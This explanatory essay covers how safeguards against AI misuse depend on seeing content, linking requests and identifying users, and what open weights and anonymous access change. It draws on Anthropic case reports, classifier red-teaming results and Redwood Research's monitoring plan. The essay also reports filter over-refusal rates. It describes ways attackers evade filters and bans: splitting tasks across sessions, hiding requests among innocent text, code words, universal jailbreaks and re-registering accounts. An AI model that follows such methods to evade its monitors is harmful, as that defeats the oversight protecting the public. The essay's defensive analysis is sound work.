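# How safeguards against AI misuse depend on observing users, and what changes with open weights and anonymous access

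## What are the safeguards, and what does a provider need to observe?

Companies that offer general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, try to stop people from using them to do harm, for instance to write fraudulent emails or plan an attack on a computer network. Most people use these models through a hosted service, which runs the model on computers the provider controls. Every request goes to those computers, either through an app or through a programming interface (API) that lets other software send requests automatically. Some developers instead publish the model itself. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run it, and the developer may never learn what they do with it.

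How much a provider can do about misuse depends on what it can observe, which varies a lot even among hosted services. Some require a name and a bank card, while others let people ask questions without an account.

### Four safeguards

The simplest safeguard is a written rule. A provider's usage policy sets out what people may and may not do with the model. It might, for example, forbid customers to generate phishing emails, which trick the recipient into giving up a password. Developers of downloadable models can write their rules into the licence. Meta attaches restrictive conditions to its Llama models, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives this as one reason why people typically do not consider them open source.

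A reputational norm is a shared expectation that people enforce by withdrawing trust or business from whoever breaks it. Suppose a marketing agency floods a shopping site with AI-written reviews from customers who do not exist. Clients may drop the agency once a journalist finds out, whatever its contract with the AI provider allowed. Such norms are still weak in AI. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that most norms work only where there is consensus and social pressure, which AI does not have yet. Its example is the norm of respecting "do not crawl" notices, which websites post to keep out programs that collect text for AI companies.

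Paid access means that people can use the model, or its stronger versions, only if they pay, for example through a monthly subscription on a bank card. The fee makes misuse in bulk more expensive. A card payment can also be traced to a person, and users would rather not lose an account with money in it.

Technical filters are separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out. If someone asks for help making a nerve agent, a filter on incoming requests can stop the message before the model processes it. If that filter misses the request, a filter on answers can still catch the response.

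Filters are easy to confuse with refusal training because they look much the same to the user, who gets no answer in either case. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, a guide for policymakers from the period of GPT-4, Clifford describes how developers make each. For refusal training, they train an existing model further (fine-tuning), for instance on irresponsible requests paired with suitable replies, or on scores that people give to the model's answers. This changes the model's parameters so that the model itself tends to decline such requests. For a filter, developers leave the original model unchanged and either train a second program on examples labelled harmful or harmless, or set another language model to judge each message.

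A filter runs on the provider's machines, so the provider can retune it quickly, apply a stricter one to some customers, and keep a record of what it blocks, but a copy of the model doesn't include the filter. A trained refusal is copied along with the model's parameters, although anyone who holds the parameters can remove it by retraining them. Neither safeguard is reliable alone, and developers increasingly use both together. Bengio and colleagues report that filters take extra computing power and fail against some attacks, and that attackers keep finding new ways around training as well. Clifford adds that a fine-tuned model also refuses some harmless requests.

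### Law, norms, markets and architecture

These safeguards match a scheme that the American law professor Lawrence Lessig devised for the early internet. In his 1999 book *Code*, Lessig argued that the design of cyberspace would determine how far anyone could control behaviour there. In the revised edition, *Code 2.0*, Lessig (2006) sorts constraints on a person into law, norms, the market and architecture. In his example of smoking, the law forbids shops to sell cigarettes to minors, a norm obliges people to ask before lighting up in someone else's car, the market sets a price, and the make of the cigarette (its smell, its nicotine) affects where and how much people smoke. That last constraint is architecture, which on a computer network means the software and hardware.

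For an AI service, the usage policy acts as law, paid access as the market, and filters and refusal training as architecture, while reputational norms are norms in Lessig's own sense. The analogy is imperfect. A provider has no police or courts of its own, so its main options against a customer who breaks the policy are to close the account or sue. Requiring card payment is also partly architecture, because it makes users easier to trace.

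Lessig separates the constraints by when they take effect and who has to act to enforce them. Law and norms penalize a person after the act, and only if somebody notices and responds. A price or a lock takes effect before the act. A lock also works without anyone present, even against a thief who doesn't know it is there.

Lessig begins his account of why some places are hard to regulate with two university networks of the mid-1990s. At the University of Chicago, anyone could plug a machine into a network socket and go online anonymously. At Harvard Law School, only members of the university could connect, they had to register their machines first, and the network's operators could trace activity back to a registered machine. Both networks led to the same internet, but only Harvard could enforce rules about what people did there. Lessig then imagines that Pennsylvania bans children from viewing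 pornography online. To enforce the ban, somebody has to know whether the user is a child, whether the user is in Pennsylvania and whether the material is pornography, and the internet of the time supplied none of these facts. In his words, "what you can't know determines what you can control". An AI provider that forbids phishing emails is in the same position. It can enforce the rule against a particular user only if it can tell that a request was for a phishing email and which user made it.

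But as Lessig points out, people also follow rules they have internalized, without thinking about being caught. A usage policy that nobody can enforce therefore still has some value, because it tells well-meaning users where the limits are, and many of them will keep to it. It has the least effect on people who set out to do harm.

Like a lock, a filter needs no guard. But a filter has to process the text of a request to judge it, whereas a lock works the same way whatever the visitor intends.

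### Content, linkage and identity

The observability of an AI service is the extent to which someone can see the content of its use, link several uses to one user, and identify that user. In Lessig's example, Pennsylvania had to know who someone was, where they were and what they were doing. With AI models, location often matters less, and it matters more whether two requests came from the same user, which Lessig discusses only in passing.

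Seeing content means that the provider, or a program acting for it, can read requests and answers. A filter may scan a message and keep nothing, or the provider may store conversations for some weeks so that its staff can review them if they learn of a problem. Clifford concedes that monitoring can compromise privacy, but points out that a provider can compile reports on broad patterns of misuse without employees examining any individual's data.

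Linkage is the ability to tell that several requests or accounts belong to one user, even without knowing the user's name. It matters because a single request often reveals little. Bengio and colleagues describe users who split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts and submit them to the model in separate conversations. A filter that judges one message at a time may pass every part. The provider has a chance of recognising the harmful task only if it can link the conversations.

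Identification ties the use to a real person or organisation, and it too comes in degrees. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig gives the example of a driver's licence. A police officer wants to know whether the driver may drive, but the card also gives the driver's name, sex, age and address, because there is no other simple way to connect the licence with the person holding it. The designer of an online check can choose to reveal less. With APIs, the customer the provider has identified is often a company that built an app on the model, and the provider may not know who is using the app.

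A service can have one part of observability without the others. The provider of a free chatbot that requires no account can read every question, but has only a network address to hint at whether two questions came from the same person. If the provider adds a login that asks only for an invented username, it can follow one user for months without knowing who they are. In a less familiar case, a business might pay by invoice under its registered name and encrypt its requests so that they can be read only inside sealed hardware that the provider's own staff cannot look into. The provider would then know who the customer is and how much it uses the service, but not what it asks.

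The safeguards differ in how much the provider must observe. A filter requires only the content of each exchange, so it works even when the user is unknown. Refusal training requires no observation by the provider, because the model that receives the request also declines it. Enforcing a usage policy requires content to find the breach and linkage to apply the penalty to whoever committed it. A lawsuit also requires a name. A reputational norm requires an identity the reputation can attach to, usually a named person or firm, though a pseudonym can serve if its owner has spent years building it up and would hate to lose it. A price alone requires none of this observation. Payment requires identification only if the provider also wants to trace it to a person.

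### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that it uses to turn a request into an answer. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them for download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so others can use the model only through hosted services.

Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of access that runs from models no outsider can use, through apps and APIs, to downloadable weights, and finally to weights, training data and code that anyone may use for any purpose. In *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma reject the division into open and closed altogether. They argue that an AI system has many components, including hardware, data, source code and weights, and that each can be more or less open. This is a fair correction to the policy debate, but the weights matter far more than the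 other components for observing users, because whoever has them can run the model without asking anyone. A developer that published its training data and code but kept the weights could still observe how people use the model, unless someone went to the great expense of training a copy from scratch.

Nobody can take published weights back. With a closed model, a developer can fix a dangerous fault on its own machines, and every user gets the corrected version with the next request. If the fault is bad enough, the developer can switch the model off. With open weights, it can only offer a new version, which people who have the old one need not install. Model hosts such as Hugging Face, which distribute downloadable models or run them for others, can delete a model from their sites. Bengio and colleagues consider that a significant barrier for casual users but not for motivated ones, who may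 have kept a copy or can find one elsewhere. According to Nobel and colleagues, SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on developers after release that no developer of a frontier open-weight model could have met, because it cannot enforce safeguards on other people's copies or repair them.

A developer can always release weights later but cannot take them back once they are published, which is a reason to wait when nobody yet knows what a model could help people do. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, an interview from the time of Meta's Llama 3, Lessig, for decades an advocate of open software, compared open-weight models to a bomb that someone gives away with no sure means of defusing it. He also said that the models of that time were unlikely to pose a significant risk, and that open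 models may be the only way for the developing world to have AI at all. His worry was therefore about later models, and whether the comparison fits a given model depends on what that model can do. Where a model can do little damage, permanence is mostly a benefit, because a researcher can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later and no company can withdraw it.

### Five settings

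The table shows what can still be observed in five settings, and who can observe it. Use is anonymous when the provider cannot tie it to a real person or to that person's earlier accounts.

| Setting | Seeing content | Linking uses | Identifying the user | Who holds what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified hosted use | Yes | Yes | Yes | The provider; a payment company may hold part of the identity record |
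| Anonymous hosted use | Yes | Within one session or account, not from one account to the next | No | The provider |
| Hosted use whose content the provider cannot read | No | Yes, if users have accounts | Yes, if the provider asks for proof | The provider holds account and billing records; the user keeps the content |
| Open weights run by a third party | If the third party chooses | If it requires accounts | If it asks for proof | The third party, not the developer |
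| Open weights run privately | Not for any outsider | Not for any outsider | At most, who downloaded the file | Whoever runs the model; a model host may have a record of the download |

In the third setting, a provider could still place a filter inside the sealed hardware. The filter would block requests as usual, but the provider would learn about blocked requests only if it had designed the system to report them.

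The fourth row covers very different businesses. A company that runs open models for paying customers can filter requests and keep records as thoroughly as the developer of any closed model, or it can do neither. Either way, the original developer cannot observe any of this. Someone who rents a computer from a cloud company and installs an open model on it falls between the last two rows, because the cloud company knows who pays for the machine but does not ordinarily look at what the customer does with it.

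Clifford writes that once a developer has released a model openly, there is no reliable way to oversee how people modify or use it. This is true for outsiders, but an organization that runs the model privately can still monitor its own users. A bank that runs an open model for its employees, for example, can log every request they make. The bank may run the model itself so that it need not send sensitive data to anyone else, which Bengio and colleagues count among the benefits of open weights.

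## How do the safeguards support one another when use is monitored?

When a provider can read requests and connect them to an account, a safeguard that fails can still leave evidence for the next one. Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives an example from northern Yemen, where a group used the company's model, Claude, in place of human software engineers. The group wanted guidance software for weapons, including a rocket and a ballistic missile with an intended range of over 2,000 kilometres.

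### From the first request to the ban

Anthropic's usage policy prohibits weapons development, so the project broke the rules from the start. Anthropic can write such a rule without observing users, but the later safeguards depend on it because staff use it to decide what to train the model to refuse and what the filters should look for. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), outside specialists in fields such as terrorism and child safety test the policy with difficult prompts, and their findings shape the policy, the training and the filters.

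The model declines some requests without anyone watching, and filters that read the content stop others. Anthropic's filters are versions of Claude trained or instructed to detect particular violations, and several can check the same conversation at once. If a filter detects a likely attempt to write malware, for example, the system can add instructions that steer Claude towards a safer answer instead of blocking the request.

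In the Yemeni case, these safeguards stopped many requests but missed others. The group hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions. Code that steers a rocket can also look much like code for a civilian drone.

A provider can then add up the warning signs from a user's requests. Clifford describes how a provider may mark a user as high-risk after a filter has repeatedly blocked their requests, and then send a warning, temporarily reduce access or impose a ban. To do this, the provider must link the requests to the same user, usually through an account. But some projects never trigger a filter. Anthropic describes a buyer in Russia who used Claude to procure goods, probably for government and defence customers. The buyer's individual requests, such as for a price quote or a list of suppliers, seemed mundane. To find patterns like this, Anthropic has a model summarise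 individual interactions and then analyse the summaries for concerns about the account as a whole.

Staff can then investigate if the company has stored the conversations. An investigation may uncover far more than the request that prompted it. In May 2026 an Anthropic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. As far as Anthropic could tell, the filter had blocked every exchange related to the request. But the work was to take place at a military research institute, so staff kept looking. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in regions Anthropic does not serve covert access to AI models.

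If staff confirm a breach, they can warn the user, switch off a tool or close the account. They only need to recognise the account to do any of these. Recognising the account is not enough to stop the same person from opening another one, and the operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days. To alert the police or another company, the provider needs a name or some technical trace, such as a server address, that others can look for. Anthropic banned the accounts it associated with the Yemeni group and shared information about the threat with government and industry partners. Other AI companies can use such warnings because the same people often use several models.

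Finally, developers can retrain the filters on content that got past them, but only if the provider kept it. Anthropic has used findings from its weapons cases this way and recently launched new filters for explosives and weapons development. These safeguards came late for the Yemeni project. The group had already test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had returned to Claude within hours to work out why it failed. It had also built simulation software that runs offline without Claude, so the group could keep using it after a ban.

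### How well the filters perform

Some of the most detailed published measurements concern Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained on artificial examples. Those examples are generated from a written list of what the model may and may not help with (the "constitution"). Claude should help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. It also required 23.7% more computing and made Claude refuse an additional 0.38% of harmless queries. In a public contest to break it, one participant found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many harmful questions.

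That version checked requests and answers separately. Attackers exploited this by scattering a harmful request among innocent material, or by having the model answer in code words, so that the request and the answer each looked harmless alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate checks with a filter that reads the answer together with the request. This was more robust but took 50% more compute to run.

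Checking in two stages reduced the computation required. The first stage is a probe, a very small calculation on the numbers that the model produces internally while it writes its answer. The probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a second filter, which needs more computation. The system then combines both scores to decide whether to block. It adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

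Anthropic tested each design by offering bounties to red-teamers, people who attack a system with its owner's permission. They had to find one method that got detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Other language models graded the answers against a checklist for each question. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions and each of those answers scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer.

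| Design | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Filter's computing cost (older design = 100) | Real queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One check on the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
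| Two stages, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final design clearly needs less computation. The evidence that it is more robust is weaker than the rates suggest, because red-teamers made so few discoveries. If it were exactly as vulnerable as the two-stage version before it, they would be expected to make about 1.7 discoveries in 198,000 attempts, and they made one. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounties over the course of the testing.

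Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours of work. Nobody in the bounty programme had found one for the previous version either, but experts outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Everyone who wrote the paper works at Anthropic.

The closest recent figure for the share of attacks blocked comes from about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The best version of the probe, used alone, let about 1.4% of these attacks succeed. Nobody had designed them to beat the probe, so a live attacker would probably succeed more often. Disguising a request to get past a filter can also make the model less useful. In two attacks examined by Cunningham and colleagues, the disguise lowered Claude's accuracy on a graduate-level science test from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other.

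In a December 2025 trial, the final system judged live traffic in the background and flagged 0.05% of real queries. Some of those queries were presumably harmful, so wrongful refusals would have affected at most one query in 2,000. Anthropic compares the 0.05% with the older design's original 0.38%, but a later, retuned version of that design had already reached 0.073%.

An average over all users also hides how unevenly refusals fall, since a virologist may trigger the filter every day while someone using Claude to plan holidays may never do so. Anthropic launched Fable 5, one of its two most capable models, in June 2026 with broad biology filters that sent flagged questions to a weaker model. By August it had rewritten the filter's rules, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut these handovers by about 85% in the company's own tests. Questions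 about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker Opus 5, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, partly because users may now search for software vulnerabilities, though they may not write programs that exploit them. Some of the improvement therefore came from permitting more requests rather than from telling harmful and harmless ones apart more accurately. The pressure to permit more is partly commercial. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models says his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards' interventions.

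Comparable numbers for other companies are hard to find. Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-tier system at OpenAI, whose first tier checks only whether a conversation is about biology, but they compare only its design with their own system's, not its results. Even a very good filter protects only the channels it runs on. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that for 11 months Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not cover exchanges between Claude and the company's contractors.

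### How bans make up for imperfect filters

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, distinguishes between testing safeguards one at a time, which helps locate particular weaknesses, and testing them in combination, which better shows how the whole system behaves. The bounty programme tested filters together with the model's refusals but left out bans. Its participants could make hundreds of thousands of attempts, whereas a customer who tried that on a monitored service might lose the account early on.

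Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were the leading models. The plan assumes that a small team of non-experts would need at least hundreds of queries, and possibly thousands, to make a biological weapon. It relies on the fact that the team would have to get past the monitoring every time, while the provider would have to catch them only once to ban them and report them to the authorities.

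If the monitoring has only a 5% chance of catching any given harmful query, and the project requires 100 queries, the chance that all of them go undetected is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The provider therefore has a 99.4% chance of catching the team before it finishes. In this example, the monitoring also flags 0.1% of harmless queries, which Redwood assumes is few enough for staff to check by hand.

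The plan combines content, linkage and identity. The provider removes biology from the main model's training data and offers it through a separate service at perhaps five times the price. Customers have to prove who they are, for instance with a passport, which makes it hard for them to hold several accounts and possible to prosecute them. A varied set of monitoring models checks every exchange, and specialists read the most suspicious ones. Anyone they catch trying to jailbreak the system loses access permanently, even if the attempt fails.

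The 99.4% figure assumes that each query carries a separate 5% chance of being caught. That risk doesn't build up for an attacker with a trick that the monitors always miss, and Redwood accepts that its plan would fail against someone who could reliably fool both the model and the monitors. It hopes that attackers will not find such a trick because they cannot experiment for long before being banned. Anthropic likewise worries more about universal jailbreaks than isolated failures, because a long project needs many answers and a method that works every time could provide all of them.

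The number of queries matters just as much. Redwood raises the possibility that 1 to 30 very good answers would be enough to be dangerous, though it doubts this. If the provider had a 5% chance of catching each query, it would catch a project of 30 queries about 79% of the time, but one of ten queries only 40% of the time. The risk also grows with the number of attackers. If 200 teams each had a 0.6% chance of evading detection, about one would be expected to succeed. Redwood proposes a tripwire that would require the provider to close the biology service or make the monitoring much more reliable if the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build bioweapons with its models.

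A provider could accept less reliable filters against cybercrime. Thousands of hackers for hire already exist, so the main danger is that AI makes their work cheaper. Redwood guesses that a provider could let through up to 100,000 malicious queries and still keep the damage below 100 million dollars. However, the provider cannot move programming to a separate service with passport checks, and bans are less effective without those checks.

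Privacy may also be an obstacle. Redwood wants users to accept that queries to powerful models are not private, much as emails to a contractor are not, and many users would refuse. Customers who fine-tune a model could also teach it things that the monitoring models do not know. The plan does not help with open models, as Redwood states at the outset. Redwood wanted red teams with expertise in both biology and AI to test the plan by trying to get about 50 harmful queries past the monitoring.

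### The avian influenza case

In a case that Anthropic discovered in May 2026, monitoring ended a project only after several weeks. A researcher outside the United States had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how highly pathogenic avian influenza, or bird flu, adapts to mammals and causes severe disease beyond the lungs and airways. The plan included introducing mutations associated with airborne spread and studying the results in animals. Bird flu has killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but does not yet pass easily from person to person, so a strain that did would be extremely dangerous.

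All the exchanges took place on two of Anthropic's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says this is because the filters on its stronger models block work on making pathogens more dangerous. Its older models have lighter safeguards, aimed mostly at keeping novices from recreating known weapons, because 2025 evaluations indicated that models of that generation were far from being able to help a skilled person do dangerous research.

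The filters therefore limited the researcher to a less capable assistant but did not end the project. Claude helped plan and design studies, analyse data, interpret experiments and edit the write-up. Anthropic describes this help as primarily clerical and far less valuable than what a stronger model would have given. That seems plausible for these models, although study design is more than clerical work in the usual sense. Anthropic withholds the institution, the country and the techniques, so outsiders cannot check its assessment.

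Anthropic also did not establish that the researcher meant any harm. The work had a credible institutional setting and was at a very early stage, and the same knowledge could help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain in time. The researcher used an email address with an automatically generated name and connected through servers in the United States. Both are suspicious, but Anthropic does not offer its service in the researcher's region, so a scientist with peaceful aims would also have had to hide their location to use Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in this and four other biology cases, but said it does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm.

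At Redwood's 5% catch rate, a project of thousands of messages would almost certainly have been detected within the first few hundred. But Redwood was describing a dedicated service with monitoring built for biology, and this researcher used models that Anthropic monitored less closely because it considered them less dangerous. The lighter safeguards were reasonable if Anthropic had judged the models correctly, but if it had underestimated the danger, the researcher would have received weeks of help before anyone intervened.

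Filters on strong models have gaps too. In another of the five cases, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a user's complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The filter allowed the request because the project aimed to weaken the virus, although the same findings could help someone make it more dangerous. Anthropic concludes that a filter cannot reliably recognise intent in such research, and that only verified users should get the most advanced biological capabilities.

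### What banned accounts can and cannot reveal

Providers can also study the accounts they ban. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards had flagged some of the accounts, and investigators had found others. Guru, Moix and Klein chose these 832 from a larger number because the records were detailed enough to classify. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, which gave them 13,873 observations.

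Most of these users wanted help with preparation. About two thirds (560 accounts) used Claude to work on malware, while only 54 used it to move from machine to machine inside a network they had already broken into. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of points for the kind of attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The 54 accounts averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

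The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. The user with the maximum risk score, who ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users did. Unlike them, this user had Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence with little human direction. A provider can detect this pattern only by looking at linked actions together. Anthropic has since extended its filters to the techniques associated with high scores and is working on ways to detect long autonomous operations.

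The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think this suggests that AI is helping attackers do more, but concede that better detection may have contributed. The two explanations are difficult to separate because the sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught and documented well. A change in whom the company catches would alter the scores even if attackers behaved as before. The study is useful for learning how detected attackers work, but much less so for estimating how many others there are.

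Enforcement totals have the same weakness on a larger scale. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024, along with 36,000 appeals, of which 1,500 succeeded. No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a third-party page that reproduces the company's figures, gives 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million for January to June 2026. If the third-party figure is right, bans rose nearly eightfold from one half-year to the next.

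Harmful use is very unlikely to have risen eightfold as well. The total includes bans for using Claude from a region Anthropic does not serve, and it counts accounts, not people. One campaign to train a rival model on Claude's answers, which Anthropic attributes to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. More users, more fake registrations or better detection would each raise the total even if the number of people trying to do harm stayed the same.

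Even if every ban were correct, the provider could not tell from the number of bans how many harmful users it had missed. A thousand correct bans could mean that it caught 1,000 of 1,100 harmful users, or 1,000 of 100,000. If the provider switched off half of its filters, the number of bans would probably fall while misuse rose. Appeals are no better as a measure of wrongful bans, since a legitimate user may move to another service instead of appealing.

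To estimate how much misuse its filters miss, a provider has to check queries they did not flag. Redwood suggests that staff audit some queries at random, in addition to the most suspicious ones. Random audits work poorly for rare misuse. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, someone who reads 10,000 of them will most likely find no harmful ones. A targeted search is more productive. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions in states it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But such a search covers only users the company has already linked to those institutions.

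## Why does losing observation weaken several safeguards at once?

A provider combines safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. This helps less when the safeguards fail for the same reason. Bans, investigations and lawsuits all need information about the user, so a provider without it can lose all three at once. Nuclear engineers have studied such failures for decades, and their methods apply fairly well to AI services. The probabilities, prices and numbers of people below are illustrative unless attributed to a named source.

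### Common-cause failure

Suppose a service has three safeguards and each misses 10% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, all three miss the same request 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that all three rely on a record of the user's earlier requests, that this record is missing 5% of the time, and that none of them works without it. All three then fail 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, of the time, roughly 50 times as often.

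Better safeguards would barely change this result. If each one missed only 1% of harmful requests, the total would fall from 5.1% to 5.0%, and adding a fourth safeguard that relied on the same record would have no greater effect. But if the provider halved the time the record is missing, the total would fall to 2.6%.

Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) defines the term as the failure of several redundant components, during the period when the plant needs them, because of a shared cause. The cause must also have a way to reach more than one component, called a coupling factor, such as a common design or the same maintenance crew. According to the NRC, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island involved common-cause failures.

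A shared cause can make components fail in different ways. In one of the NRC's examples, a plant has poor control over its maintenance procedures. One valve fails because its switch was set wrongly, and a second could fail because its seal was fitted wrongly. Finding the second valve's switch in order therefore doesn't rule out the shared cause. Similarly, when a provider cannot tell who its users are, a ban fails because the user comes back under another name, and a lawsuit fails because nobody knows whom to sue.

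Observability is most like a support system that several safety systems share, a kind of dependency the NRC treats as a separate category. If pumps and valves run on the same electricity supply, they all stop working when it fails, even though none of them is broken. The NRC describes such dependencies as a result of the plant's design, so engineers can map them in advance. An AI provider can do the same, for example by listing the safeguards that use stored conversations before it stops storing them.

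Even a rare shared cause can make safeguards much more likely to fail together. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its analysts, describes the beta factor model, which divides each component's failures into a fraction β (beta) that affects the whole group at once and a remainder that affects components separately. Suppose again that each of three safeguards fails 10% of the time, but only a tenth of those failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1). All three then fail together about 1.1% of the time, more than ten times as often as if their failures were independent.

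However, losing observation seldom disables every safeguard, since refusal training works whether or not anyone is watching. If the missing record disabled two of the three safeguards while the third still caught 90% of harmful requests, the chance of all three failing would be 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.6%. That is about six times the figure for independent safeguards, but far below the 5.1% for losing all three at once. The NRC's risk models use a more detailed method than the beta factor partly because a shared cause may disable two components but not a third.

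Separating safeguards also makes them less likely to fail together. A preliminary NRC review of 341 common-cause failures between 1989 and 2021 found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. Until it has better data, the NRC tells its analysts to multiply the usual probabilities by 0.1 for failures across units. Reactor data cannot show how large the effect would be for AI, but the reasoning is similar. A chemical supplier can keep checking its customers even after an AI provider has lost track of one of them.

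Unlike a pump, an attacker may look for the conditions under which a safeguard will fail. Suppose one of 20 equally good AI services lets people in anonymously. A user who picks a service at random has a 5% chance of landing on it, but someone who wants to avoid bans will choose it deliberately, so for that person the shared dependency fails close to 100% of the time. Open weights have the same effect, and the attacker doesn't even have to search for a careless provider.

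### Repeated attempts

Attackers can also try more than once, so a safeguard that usually works may only delay them. The length of the delay and the resources they must spend depend on what happens after a failed attempt.

Suppose an attacker needs a single harmful answer. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, and after each failed attempt the provider closes the account with probability d. Every account, including the first, costs c. After a closure, c is the re-entry cost, which can include time and risk as well as money.

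Let s be the chance that the attacker succeeds before losing a given account. The next attempt may succeed, with probability p. Or it may fail without leading to a ban, with probability (1−p)(1−d), and then the attacker is in the same position as before. This gives

s = p + (1−p)(1−d)s, and therefore s = p / (p + (1−p)d).

On average the attacker needs 1/s accounts, so the expected cost of a first success is c(1 + d(1−p)/p).

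With p = 0.01 and d = 0.2, the chance of success is 4.8% per account, so the attacker needs about 21 accounts on average. These cost about $1,040 in total at $50 each, or about $21 at $1 each. If the attacker cannot replace a closed account, the overall chance of success stays at 4.8%. The filter and the ban rate are the same in all three cases, which differ only in how hard it is to replace a closed account.

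| Illustrative case | p | d | Chance per account | Accounts needed | Cost at $50 each | Cost at $1 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.01 | 0.2 | 4.8% | 20.8 | $1,040 | $21 |
| Attempts succeed half as often | 0.005 | 0.2 | 2.5% | 40.8 | $2,040 | $41 |
| Bans half as likely | 0.01 | 0.1 | 9.2% | 10.9 | $545 | $11 |
| No bans | 0.01 | 0 | 100% | 1 | $50 | $1 |
| Half of attempts succeed | 0.5 | 0.2 | 83% | 1.2 | $60 | $1.20 |
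| Nearly all attempts succeed | 0.9 | 0.2 | 98% | 1.02 | $51 | $1.02 |

Halving the success rate of attacks roughly doubles the attacker's costs, and halving the provider's ban rate roughly halves them. When the success rate is low, the costs depend mainly on the ratio of the ban rate to the success rate, so doubling the ban rate helps the provider about as much as halving the success rate.

Bans do not change how many attempts a persistent attacker needs. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the average is 100, whether the provider bans nobody or bans after every failure. Without bans, the attacker makes all 100 attempts from one account. If each failure leads to a ban with probability d = 0.2, the attacker needs about 21 accounts on average. Bans therefore work by making the attacker pay for access repeatedly, and they achieve little if access is almost free.

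As p approaches 1, bans stop mattering because few attempts fail and trigger them. Even if the provider closed the account after every failed attempt, an attacker with p = 0.9 would succeed on the first account 90% of the time. A provider that cannot read requests is close to this situation. Unless it has a filter in the sealed part of the system, p rises because no filter is running, and d falls towards zero because nobody notices the failures. Losing linkage or identity mostly lowers c, since the attacker can open another account that looks like a new customer's.

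This also changes how to read Redwood Research's 99.4% figure, which is the chance that a project of 100 queries fails when each query has a 5% chance of being detected. The calculation assumes that detection ends the project. If the team can instead open a new account and continue where it stopped, 100 queries lead to about five bans, so the team can finish with about six accounts, which would cost $300 at $50 each. For cybercrime, where a provider may have no identity checks, Redwood suggests that the provider estimate the total damage and start requiring checks if the total passes some threshold.

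A provider cannot simply raise d to 1, because filters also flag harmless requests. Imagine a heavy user who sends 2,000 harmless requests through a filter that wrongly flags one in 2,000. If the provider closes accounts after 20% of flags, this user has an 18% chance of losing the account. A better rule is to wait for repeated flags, as in the bans that Clifford describes. If the provider closes an account only after the fifth flag, the harmless user's risk falls to about 0.4%. The attacker still has only five attempts, and a 4.9% chance of success, almost the same as before. The rule requires the provider to know that the same user made all five requests, so losing linkage means being harsher to harmless users or easier on attackers. (A virologist might still reach five flags in a week.)

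### When attackers learn

The formula treats attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed. But real attackers learn from failure, and one person's attempts tend to succeed or fail together.

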